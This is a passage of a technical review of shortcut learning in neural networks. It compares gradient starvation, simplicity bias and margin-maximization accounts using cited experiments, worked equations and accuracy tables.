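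Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on "two moons", two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a very small margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalization or the Adam optimizer. However, the standard run in this comparison lasted 10,000 steps, which is not long for a process whose direction changes at a rate of 1/log t.

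### A penalty on confidence

If excessive confidence causes starvation, limiting confidence should relieve it. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared logits. A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning another one, and the penalty discourages the first option. In their linearized theory, the penalty removes the coupling between examples altogether.

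They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. They also colored each digit red or green. The color matches the label on 80% of examples in one part of the training data and 90% in another, but on only 10% of the test data. On CelebA, the task was again to tell blond hair from dark.

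| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |

For comparison, a network trained on Colored MNIST in grayscale reached 73.0%. Invariant risk minimization, which needs separate training sets where the shortcut differs in strength, reached 67.1%.

The network trained with spectral decoupling still used the color shortcut. When Pezeshki and colleagues erased the digits and left only misleading colors, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in its wrong answers than the ordinary network, which was completely confident, and when the digits were restored, their shapes could outweigh the color.

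The tuning weakens these results. On Colored MNIST, all the compared methods were tuned on the test data, and the paper warns that this isn't a valid assumption in general. The search started the penalty at step 450, which is also where ordinary overfitting begins, so that setting may be possible to choose without test data. The CelebA version has four settings, two for each class, chosen to give the best worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups.

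Colored MNIST is also an odd test of starvation. Color predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so even a statistically ideal model would follow the color when the two disagree. An ordinary network that does the same hasn't necessarily failed to learn the digit. Even where the penalty helps, starvation may not be the reason, since the theory that margin maximization strengthens shortcuts offers another explanation.

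### Networks that ignore everything but the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, designed datasets whose features they could rank by simplicity. In a "linear" feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in several bands along the axis, so a classifier needs a threshold at every change. One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-band slab features, and each of the 50 features predicts the label perfectly by itself.

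To find out which features a trained network used, they randomized some of them, giving each test example the values from another example picked at random. This breaks the link between those features and the label but changes nothing else about them. Randomizing the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomizing all the slabs at once, even when there were 249, didn't change the predictions and barely changed the logits. The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the slabs when the linear feature was missing, so the slabs weren't too hard to learn.

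Larger networks behaved the same way on images. Shah and colleagues placed handwritten digits above photographs, so that one class showed a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. Randomizing the photograph didn't affect how well they separated the classes, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

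However, these experiments provide little evidence about the late phase. Each run ended when the training loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 passes through the data. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6 on a typical example, so most of the runs probably ended about where the late phase begins.

The accompanying theorem covers even less of training. It considers a one-hidden-layer ReLU network and data with one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise inputs. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with the number of inputs d, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d. The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is exactly zero for margins m above 1, whereas the logistic loss is positive at every margin. These weights already put the margins close to 1, so training with the hinge loss has almost no late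 phase, and the network never learns what it hasn't learned by then.

### Availability against predictivity

Simplicity is only one property that gives a feature an advantage. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In their synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time, and they varied the shortcut's predictivity and scale. They compared each trained model with the best possible classifier for the same data, which also relies somewhat on the shortcut, and counted only the model's additional reliance as bias.

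Networks preferred a shortcut to a more predictive core feature when the shortcut's scale was large enough. This bias increased with depth and was stronger in ReLU and tanh networks than in linear ones, which had almost none. In images of a colored circle and a colored square, a ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when its color was less predictive of the label. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, or removing the background's color each improved accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

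Linear models show almost no bias on these synthetic data because both features are noisy, so the classes overlap and the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A feature's scale, which gave the shortcut an eightyfold head start in the two-feature example, affects how quickly training reaches that minimum but has little effect on where it is. For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues offer a theory in which the final solution itself depends on scale. They treat a wide two-layer network as a fixed-kernel model, approximate the ReLU kernel by a quadratic, and find that the network is always biased toward the more available of two equally predictive features. The predicted effect is subtle, since it first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure.

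This mechanism differs from gradient starvation. The theory does not address shrinking gradients, and a shortcut favored by the final solution would persist even if the gradients never shrank.

### Is starvation only a delay?

In the equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the rare feature's gradient is small but not zero, so its contribution never stops growing, and the bound on that contribution loosens as the network becomes more confident. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude only that starvation "could slow down the learning of certain features". The factor g(m) also multiplies the gradients of both features, so it slows the shortcut as much as the core feature. On this view, a network trained for long enough would learn every feature.

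The two-feature example shows how much patience that could take. Remove the counterexamples, so that p = 0, and keep B = 10. The equations become

ds/dt = 100 g(c + s)

dc/dt = g(c + s)

If both start at zero, the shortcut's contribution s is always 100 times the core feature's contribution c. Without the shortcut, c would reach 1 at t = 2.7. With it, c reaches 1 only when the total margin reaches 101, at about t = 7 × 10^41. Even then, the model would still follow the shortcut, with a margin of −99 on any new example where the features disagree. Starvation explains why c grows so slowly, but the 100-to-1 ratio comes from the shortcut's larger scale, and further training does not change it.

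The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues gives mixed support to this case. As weight decay tends to zero, the minimum it describes approaches the max-margin solution, which can be worked out directly for two examples. In the paper's numerical illustration, δ is 0.6, the weak feature has a strength of 2, and the strong feature's strength ranges from 2 to 6. Throughout that range, the max-margin solution gives both examples the same margin, and the responses to the two features stay in a ratio of 7 to 1. Strengthening the strong feature reduces the response to the weak one by a fixed amount, which matters less as the logits grow. Above a strength of about 6.1, however, example B alone determines the max-margin solution, and any further strengthening permanently reduces the weak feature's share.

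The best evidence that entrenchment can be permanent in nonlinear networks comes from Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on the cross-entropy loss in infinitesimal steps. They assumed that the features are independent of one another within each class. One feature is linear, with each class at least 1 away from zero. The others need a nonlinear boundary, for example because they are 0 in one class and ±1 in the other. Morwani, Batra and colleagues proved that if the network's weights converge in direction, the limit is a max-margin network that uses only the linear feature, however many nonlinear features there are.

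Here the late phase can't bring in the other features, because the solution it converges to doesn't use them. Shah and colleagues argued that a large-margin network would use every feature, but by margin they meant distance in the input space, whereas the margin in this theorem is relative to the size of the weights. The theorem assumes convergence instead of proving it and gives no convergence rate. It also requires the linear feature to separate the classes by a wide gap, so it doesn't cover a simple feature that separates them only narrowly.

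Morwani and colleagues obtained a similar result for the fixed-kernel regime on a more specialized dataset. They also trained one-hidden-layer networks on the features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. When the starting weights were of the kind the main theorem assumes, the number of directions that the first layer effectively used fell sharply toward the end of training. On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions ended up determining nearly all the predictions. Swapping those three between images lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, while swapping everything else lowered it only to 91.5%. Late training therefore narrowed the set of features the network used. But three directions can encode either the bird or the background, so this isn't direct evidence that the network relied on the shortcut.

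### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Most of these proofs and experiments use a shortcut that is right on every training example, and the argument for displacement does not cover that case. A network that classifies images by the digit, without using the truck, makes no training mistakes to correct. Whether starvation also protects a shortcut that fails on some training examples is a separate question.

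The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues doesn't extend to data with counterexamples. In their setup, the strong feature favors the right label on both examples. Reversing the sign of δ makes it favor the wrong label on example B, which turns B into a counterexample. For small δ, the same calculation then gives the opposite result, and strengthening the strong feature *raises* the network's final response to the weak one. This happens because the strong feature now lowers the margin on example B, which increases that example's gradient, and most of this gradient goes to the weak feature.

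Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the same effect in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their inputs were sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They trained 30 networks of each kind for 15,000 passes and counted how many ever reached 100% accuracy on sequences where the shortcut is wrong:

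| Minority share p | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 77% |

(A head is one of the parallel units that a transformer layer uses to combine information from different positions.) The two-layer networks did best when counterexamples were rarest. Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut saturates, meaning it solves the majority examples so well that they stop producing gradient. On their account, the counterexamples then determine the updates, which frees the network from the shortcut. At the end of training with p = 0.1, the gradient from the counterexamples was on average about 17 times as large as the majority's.

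A large minority gradient isn't enough to move a network off the shortcut, though. In the one-layer, one-head networks it was almost nine times the majority's, but they stayed on the shortcut for the whole run. At p = 0.5 the shortcut carries no information, so those networks failed to learn the sum for some other reason, and learning the shortcut first may be part of the reason networks succeeded at p = 0.1. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks reached 100% at p = 0.1, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

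Other results show shortcuts persisting even when some training examples contradict them. In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, if p shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the counterexamples, even after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Large margins on the majority slow the learning, as in the original account of starvation. Memorization plays no part, because every step uses new examples. But the proof covers only that stretch of training and doesn't establish whether the network recovers later.

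Memorization probably does matter in another experiment by Shah and colleagues. They made the linear feature noisy by giving 10% of the examples values near zero that were unrelated to the label, so it could predict at most 95% of labels correctly. The accompanying seven-band slabs still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks still used only the linear feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the linear feature alone allows, so they must have fitted most of the remaining examples in a way that didn't carry over to new ones. Once fitted, these counterexamples no longer produce much gradient, which is a reason to doubt that the late phase would displace the shortcut. However, the misleading values were all close to zero, so the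 shortcut contradicted the labels only weakly.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report that networks trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned the color quickly, but the digit became dominant later. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the color's advantage persisted, although the noise contained no information about the label. Memorization could also explain this, because noise makes each image easier to tell apart from the others.

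Li and colleagues also found that smaller batches reduced reliance on the shortcut. They explain this with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which training examples act as players that reinforce either a shortcut subnetwork or a core subnetwork. In the model, gradient descent on the full dataset favors the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches shifts learning toward the core feature. The analysis uses a squared-error loss, so it leaves out the vanishing gradients behind starvation. It also assumes that the core subnetwork already exists early in training, but a starved network might never have formed one.

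## The case that margin maximization strengthens the shortcut

Most data are less tidy than the two-feature example used to argue for displacement, where the max-margin solution puts no weight on the shortcut. If some examples show the core feature less clearly than others, or if the model can memorize the examples that contradict the shortcut, the max-margin solution may use the shortcut too. Longer training then can't remove the shortcut, because training approaches a solution that includes it.

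### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked why classifiers rely on shortcuts even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. To rule out the simpler explanations, they built tasks in which the core feature always predicts the label and has the same distribution in training and testing, the shortcut takes only two values, and the two features are independent within each class.

In one task, a linear classifier had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The core input consisted of enough random features computed from the image for a linear model to separate the classes. The shortcut was one additional number, +B or −B. Nagarajan and colleagues varied how often the shortcut matched the label in training, from half the time to always, and tested on images where it never did. The more reliable the shortcut was in training, the less accurate the max-margin classifier became.

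Nagarajan and colleagues explain this by the length of the weight vector. The shortest core-only vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1 gets longer as the training set grows. They observed this but did not prove it, and suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. Because counterexamples are few, a short core-only vector can fit them, while fitting the whole training set takes a much longer one. They call this gap *geometric skew*. The max-margin solution is the shortest vector that fits every image, so it can save length by using the shortcut for the majority and a small core component for the counterexamples.

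A small variation on the two-feature example shows the saving. Let B = 1, and let the core input be y on every counterexample but only 0.2y on the hardest majority examples. The max-margin weights then have to satisfy

0.2u + v ≥ 1 and u − v ≥ 1

Without the shortcut (v = 0), the core weight u has to be 5. The shortest solution is u = 1.67 and v = 0.67, with a length of only 1.80. If the shortcut reverses at test time, this model still classifies an example with a core input of y correctly, by a margin of 1, but it misclassifies every example with a core input weaker than 0.4y.

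Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds for the general case. Let r be the length of the shortest core-only vector that fits the counterexamples, divided by the length of the one that fits all the data. For B = 1, and leaving out some correction terms, the shortcut weight v in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is below 1/16, v exceeds 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a margin by more than 1, enough to misclassify an example whose training margin was exactly 1. When r is close to 1, v must be close to zero. The minority share p matters because a smaller minority usually has a smaller r.

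The same geometry may affect neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose color predicted the class only during training, which lowered a ResNet's test accuracy by about 10% or more. In another experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and label. Accuracy still fell by about 20% or more when every test picture was green. The researchers attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels. These experiments don't isolate geometric skew, because slow convergence could also have made the networks rely on the shortcut.

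### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call the effect of slow convergence *statistical skew*. It occurs even when the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. They proved that, without geometric skew, the ratio s/c shrinks no faster than a constant divided by log t. The upper bound is proportional to

ln((1 − p)/p) / ln t

so convergence is slower when counterexamples are rarer, as in the two-feature example.

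An experiment tested the effect in networks using two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that didn't. The matching copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Yet a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut after training on the unbalanced set.

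Statistical skew slows convergence to the max-margin solution, so longer training should eventually overcome it. Geometric skew is harder to overcome because the max-margin solution itself uses the shortcut.

### The cost of memorizing

A large model can also fit its counterexamples by memorizing them, as in the synthetic experiment described earlier. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* repeats the comparison on image datasets, changing only model size. The training loss weights the groups equally, so each counterexample counts more than a majority example.

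| Worst-group error | Best small model | Models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

In both cases, average test error fell as model size increased. The best small models did not fit their training data perfectly. On CelebA, the small model misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group.

The paper explains this by how many examples a classifier has to memorize. In its theoretical model, both features are noisy. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorize the examples where noise makes that feature misleading, which are a fixed fraction of the dataset. One that relies on a cleaner shortcut has to memorize only the counterexamples. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, so if counterexamples are rare enough, the shortest weight vector uses the shortcut. The theorem covers datasets with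 p of at most 1/2001 and a shortcut much less noisy than the core feature. Given enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

The argument also explains why weighting the groups didn't help the large models. Like duplicating examples, weighting them leaves the max-margin solution unchanged. Deleting majority examples changes it, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of any model trained on the full weighted dataset.

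These experiments vary model size, not training length, so they don't show that reliance on the shortcut grew during the late phase. The core feature is also noisy, so even a statistically ideal classifier would use the shortcut, as with Colored MNIST.

### A perfect core feature and a preference for the shortcut

Puli and colleagues removed this limitation by making the core feature predict the label perfectly. They added noise inputs to the two-feature example, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. They then trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs, B = 10 and p = 0.1. In the test set they reversed the correlation, so the shortcut was wrong on 90% of examples.

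After 50,000 passes, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. In the first 10,000 passes, accuracy reached about 90% on new majority examples and about 30% on new counterexamples, while the training loss on counterexamples approached zero. The model was therefore using the noise inputs to memorize the counterexamples, although one weight on the core feature would have classified everything correctly. The test accuracy of a two-layer network with 100 inputs and 3,000 examples also remained below 40% after 40,000 passes.

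Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to margin maximization, and support this with a theorem. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of counterexamples and d the number of inputs. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for n above N₀, the max-margin solution has s > c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) whenever

k < n/10

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)

B > C₂ √(d/k)

Counterexamples must be rare, the noise inputs must have enough capacity for the model to memorize them, and the shortcut must be large enough in scale that the model can use it with a small weight. When all three conditions hold, the model gets more than half of new counterexamples wrong, because their average margin, c − s, is negative and a new example's noise is as likely to raise its margin as to lower it.

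The proof compares the smallest-norm solution that favors the core feature with a specific alternative that gives the core feature no weight. This alternative fits the majority with the shortcut. To fit the counterexamples, it multiplies each one's noise vector by its label, adds the results, and uses a scaled copy of the sum as weights on the noise inputs. Each counterexample's own noise vector then raises its margin in proportion to d. The effect on a majority example is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size grows only like √d. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore memorize the counterexamples with little effect on the majority.

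A corollary extends the result to models with fewer inputs than training examples, even though people usually blame memorization on models having too many parameters. But the proof relies on very large numbers. The constant C₂ is about 0.7, but C₁ is more than 5 million. With a single counterexample among 1,000 examples, the guarantee begins at roughly 45 million inputs, and the corollary needs more than 100 million examples. Constants like these are often far larger than necessary, so the theorem shows that the effect exists but not the scale at which it begins.

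### When is memorizing cheaper than the core feature?

For a rough estimate, suppose each majority example has a margin of 1, with a from the shortcut and 1 − a from the core feature. The core weight is then 1 − a and the shortcut weight is a/B. From here on, d counts only the noise inputs.

On a counterexample, the two features together supply (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a, so memorization has to add the missing 2a. A noise vector has a squared length of about d, so raising one margin by 2a adds about (2a)²/d to the squared norm of the weights. For k counterexamples, the total is

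squared norm ≈ (1 − a)² + a² (1/B² + 4k/d)

which is smallest at

a = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d)

With B = 10, k = 100 and d = 4,000, a is 0.90, so the max-margin solution relies mostly on the shortcut. With k = 1,000, a is 0.50 and it relies about equally on both features. Memorizing takes larger weights when there are fewer noise inputs, and a tends to zero as the noise inputs disappear, as in the original two-feature example. For a loud shortcut, the balance shifts from one feature to the other at about four noise inputs per counterexample.

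The estimate ignores interference between noise vectors. Because these vectors are not exactly perpendicular, memorizing one example also shifts the margins of others. For Puli and colleagues' run, with about 300 noise inputs and 100 counterexamples, the estimate gives a = 0.43. This value slightly favors the core feature, so the estimate doesn't explain why the model followed the shortcut.

Interference makes the discrepancy larger. It can be included with a large-sample approximation for normally distributed inputs, based on a result known as the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. For 1,000 examples, 100 counterexamples and B = 10, the max-margin solutions are approximately:

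| Noise inputs | Rough estimate: s and c | With interference: s and c |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.43 and 0.57 | 0.09 and 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.62 and 0.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.11 |

(With interference, s and c need not add up to 1, because the noise inputs also contribute to the majority's margins.)

By this calculation, the max-margin solution for the 300-input run relies almost entirely on the core feature and would classify nearly every test example correctly, so the run's poor accuracy must have another cause. Perhaps 50,000 passes were too few to get near that solution, or the optimizer was maximizing a different kind of margin. Either way, the paper's main experiment is weak evidence for its main claim. With 200 inputs, Puli and colleagues found a model that gave the shortcut some weight but still reached 100% test accuracy. They cite it to show that a nonzero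 shortcut weight, which Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem establishes, need not cause errors.

Another of their runs fits the theory much better. With 800 inputs, the calculation gives the shortcut a small lead, which implies a test accuracy of about 51%. Puli and colleagues trained this version with a very small amount of weight decay (10⁻⁸), which should bring the model close to the max-margin direction, and got about 50%. Stronger weight decay lowered accuracy. They explain that when the weights must stay small, the model can lower the loss more by using the shortcut and the noise than by using the core feature. The norm-hierarchy account predicts the opposite effect of weight decay.

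Even where the theory applies, "strengthens" may be too strong. With 4,000 noise inputs, the shortcut's contribution to the logit keeps growing as the weights grow, whereas without noise inputs it levels off at 1.10. But the shortcut grows 80 times as fast as the core feature early in training, and the ratio of s to c ends at about 7 to 1. Late training therefore entrenches the shortcut, reducing its lead without ending it. Late training would increase the lead only if the ratio started below its max-margin value, and neither the theorem nor the published accuracy curves establish that it does.

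### Equal margins instead of large ones

If maximizing margins favors the shortcut, training for equal margins might not. In the two-feature example, the margins of the majority and the counterexamples differ by 2s, so a model that gives both groups equal margins must have s = 0. Puli and colleagues proved that this remains true with noise inputs, as long as there are fewer inputs than training examples. With probability 1, a linear model that gives every example exactly the same margin then puts weight only on the core feature, because the noise inputs can't offset the difference of 2s on every example at once.

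This guarantee does not hold when there are more inputs than examples, because many different solutions then give equal margins. This is usually true of large networks, so for them the case for equal margins depends on experiments.

Puli and colleagues designed a family of losses, called *margin control*, that fall as the margin rises to a chosen value and then rise again. The simplest to describe is σ-stitch. Up to a threshold u it is the ordinary logistic loss, and beyond u it is that loss reflected:

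loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) if m ≤ u

loss = log(1 + e^(−(2u − m))) if m > u

An example whose margin is 2 above the threshold therefore has the same loss as one whose margin is 2 below it. A model that relies on the shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the counterexamples, so it can't bring both groups to the threshold without changing how it uses the features. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared logits that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to remedy starvation, is a related method. On the 300-input data, margin control raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes.

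The researchers also tested margin control on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. They compared margin control with Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The first number in each cell is the worst-group accuracy when the researchers tuned the method using validation examples with known groups. The second is the worst-group accuracy when they tuned it using only class labels.

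| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8%, 57.5% | 70.8%, 69.1% | 60.1%, 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2%, 53.3% | 71.7%, 71.7% | 69.9%, 53.4% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1%, 76.7% | 75.9%, 74.5% | 67.8%, 66.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4%, 70.3% | 80.5%, 78.7% | 69.9%, 67.8% |

Margin control beat ordinary training on all three datasets, and its advantage over Just Train Twice was largest when the groups were unknown. This is useful because people often don't know which shortcuts their data contain. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points even with the same method of tuning. The margin-control losses also had separate settings for each class, so there was more to tune. Ordinary training can do much better or worse depending on its learning rate and weight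 decay.

The results also don't establish why the losses work. The losses change training as soon as margins approach the threshold, and they both even out the margins and keep the gradients from fading, so an improvement in worst-group accuracy is compatible with both the margin theory and gradient starvation.

### Why does penalizing large logits help?

Puli and colleagues reject starvation as the explanation for spectral decoupling. Their argument concerns the assumptions of the theorem by Pezeshki and colleagues, that each example consists mostly of its own feature and overlaps little with the others. In a linear model, this means any two input vectors are nearly perpendicular.

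The data in the 300-input experiment clearly violate the theorem's assumptions. For two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value, the product of the shortcut inputs is 10 × 10 = 100, and the product of the core inputs is 1. Their inner product is therefore 101 plus a random noise term that is positive for about half of such pairs, whereas perpendicular vectors would have an inner product of zero. Spectral decoupling still raises test accuracy to 100%. Puli and colleagues conclude that the preference for equal margins can account for this success, but the starvation theory can't.

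This objection works well against the theorem but less well against starvation itself, which doesn't require perpendicular inputs. In the two-feature equations, the factor g(m) slows the core feature however much the examples overlap. A penalty on large logits stops g(m) from shrinking toward zero, so the core feature can keep growing at a useful speed.

The 300-input run may even favor this reading. If its max-margin solution relies on the core feature, as the calculation with interference indicates, ordinary training fails because it doesn't reach that solution in time. The penalty replaces a limit at infinitely large weights with a minimum at finite ones, which training can reach much sooner. With 800 or more noise inputs, the limit itself favors the shortcut, so faster training alone wouldn't help. Each explanation may therefore be right for different data. Training the ordinary model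 much longer in both settings could distinguish the two explanations, since only starvation predicts an eventual recovery.

### Shortcuts without margin maximization

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that networks rely on shortcuts even without margin maximization. If so, margin maximization can't be the only cause. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns across the data that the network learns independently of one another, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. Lim and colleagues treat these patterns as the network's features.

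They analyzed a linear network on data that form clusters. The shortcut defines the large clusters and the counterexamples form small ones. In the kernel, directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The more important result is about the end of training with a squared-error loss, which has its minimum at finite weights and doesn't push margins toward infinity. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster that contains a share π of the data has size

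π / (V + π)

where V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster contains 45% of the data and another 5%. At V = 0.5 their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the model relies far more on the large cluster's direction. At V = 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the difference nearly disappears. The imbalance in this model therefore comes from variation within the clusters, combined with their unequal sizes.

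Lim and colleagues then considered spectral decoupling with a very strong penalty, and proved that the relative weights approach those of the squared-error solution. The reason is simple. A strong penalty keeps every margin m close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, log 2 − m/2. Adding the penalty (λ/2)m² gives, apart from a constant,

(λ/2) (m − 1/(2λ))²

which is a squared error with a target margin of 1/(2λ). If squared-error training relies on the shortcut, so does training with a strong logit penalty. In a small experiment with four clusters in the plane, a two-layer ReLU network behaved as predicted. With the stronger penalty, its decision boundary moved to the one that squared error produced. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bias toward large margins is "not the only cause" of shortcut learning.

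That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues' result for equal margins, because the two papers assume different data. With a perfect core feature, fewer inputs than examples and at least one counterexample, a linear model can reduce the squared error to zero only by giving every example the same margin, which requires ignoring the shortcut. Lim and colleagues' clusters vary internally and overlap slightly, so no feature is perfect and the squared error can't reach zero. Their formula describes the best linear fit to the whole training distribution, so more training or more data of the same kind wouldn't change it. The perpendicular clusters in the formula are also a special case, in which the small clusters lack the shortcut rather than contradict it.

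Lim and colleagues' experiments on real images give only modest support to the theory. Using 500 training images each from Waterbirds and CelebA, they measured how closely the top eigenvectors of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel matched the true labels and a set of "shortcut labels" meant to capture what the network had learned. The shortcut labels matched the kernel better. They also agreed better with the network's test predictions, but this is expected because Lim and colleagues chose them by inspecting those predictions. The match with the kernel is more informative, but it mainly shows that such labels are easy for the network to learn, and it doesn't separate an effect of the loss from an effect of the data.

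## How many counterexamples the data contain, and how long displacement takes

If the training data contain no counterexamples, all three views predict that the shortcut stays. Their predictions differ once the data contain a few. According to the max-margin argument for displacement, even one counterexample is eventually enough to displace the shortcut. If gradient starvation occurs, the model may learn the core feature from rare counterexamples too slowly to matter. According to the theory that margin maximization strengthens shortcuts, the result depends on how easily the model can memorize the counterexamples.

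The minority share p affects how fast a network learns the core feature, while the number of distinct counterexamples affects whether it can memorize them instead. In a training set of fixed size, changing one changes the other. Training on new examples at every step isolates the effect of p, because memorizing an example doesn't help if the network never sees it again.

### Learning at a reduced speed

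In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets where they could set each feature's difficulty. Every input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of one group of entries and always equals the label. The shortcut is a simpler function of another group and equals the label in a fraction 1 − p of the examples. The remaining entries are irrelevant.

In one version, both functions are parities, which are products of all the entries in the group. Long parities are very hard to learn because the label looks random until the network uses every entry in the group. The other version uses "staircase" functions, built from sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where learning the early terms helps the network learn the later ones.

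For parities, the shortcut's gradient at the start of training is proportional to ½ − p and the core feature's to ½, so their ratio contains the same factor of 1 − 2p as in the two-feature example. Each gradient also shrinks steeply as its parity gets longer, so a short parity has a head start, as the shortcut did in that example when its scale B was large.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature learns more slowly. Suppose that one part of the network gives the shortcut its best logit, ln((1 − p)/p), and the rest has learned nothing yet. The network then assigns the wrong label a probability of p on majority examples and 1 − p on counterexamples. These probabilities are also the steepness of the loss, so the majority contributes (1 − p) × p to the core feature's gradient and the counterexamples contribute p × (1 − p). The total is 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ when there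 is no useful shortcut. The core feature therefore learns at

4p(1 − p)

times its normal speed. That is 0.36 at p = 0.1 and 0.04 at p = 0.01. The two groups contribute equally however rare the counterexamples are, because each counterexample pulls harder in proportion to its rarity.

The slowdown eases as the core feature grows. In Qiu and colleagues' formula for later training, the factor rises toward the square root of its early value. This limit is 2√(p(1 − p)), which equals 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 0.2 at p = 0.01.

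They trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on fresh data and measured how long each took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which means 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. The training time barely changed until the shortcut agreed with the label on about 80% of examples, then rose sharply. Even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. But the networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the shortcut agreed with the label on 99% of examples. This is good evidence that, with unlimited fresh data, having few counterexamples delays displacement but doesn't prevent it.

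The calculation assumes that the network fully learns the shortcut before it starts learning the core feature. That was roughly true for parities but not for staircases, where networks learned both features at the same time. This matters for methods like Just Train Twice, which treat a network's early mistakes as likely counterexamples. On the staircase data, of all the examples that were either flagged by these methods or real counterexamples, fewer than half were both.

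### What happens to the shortcut afterwards

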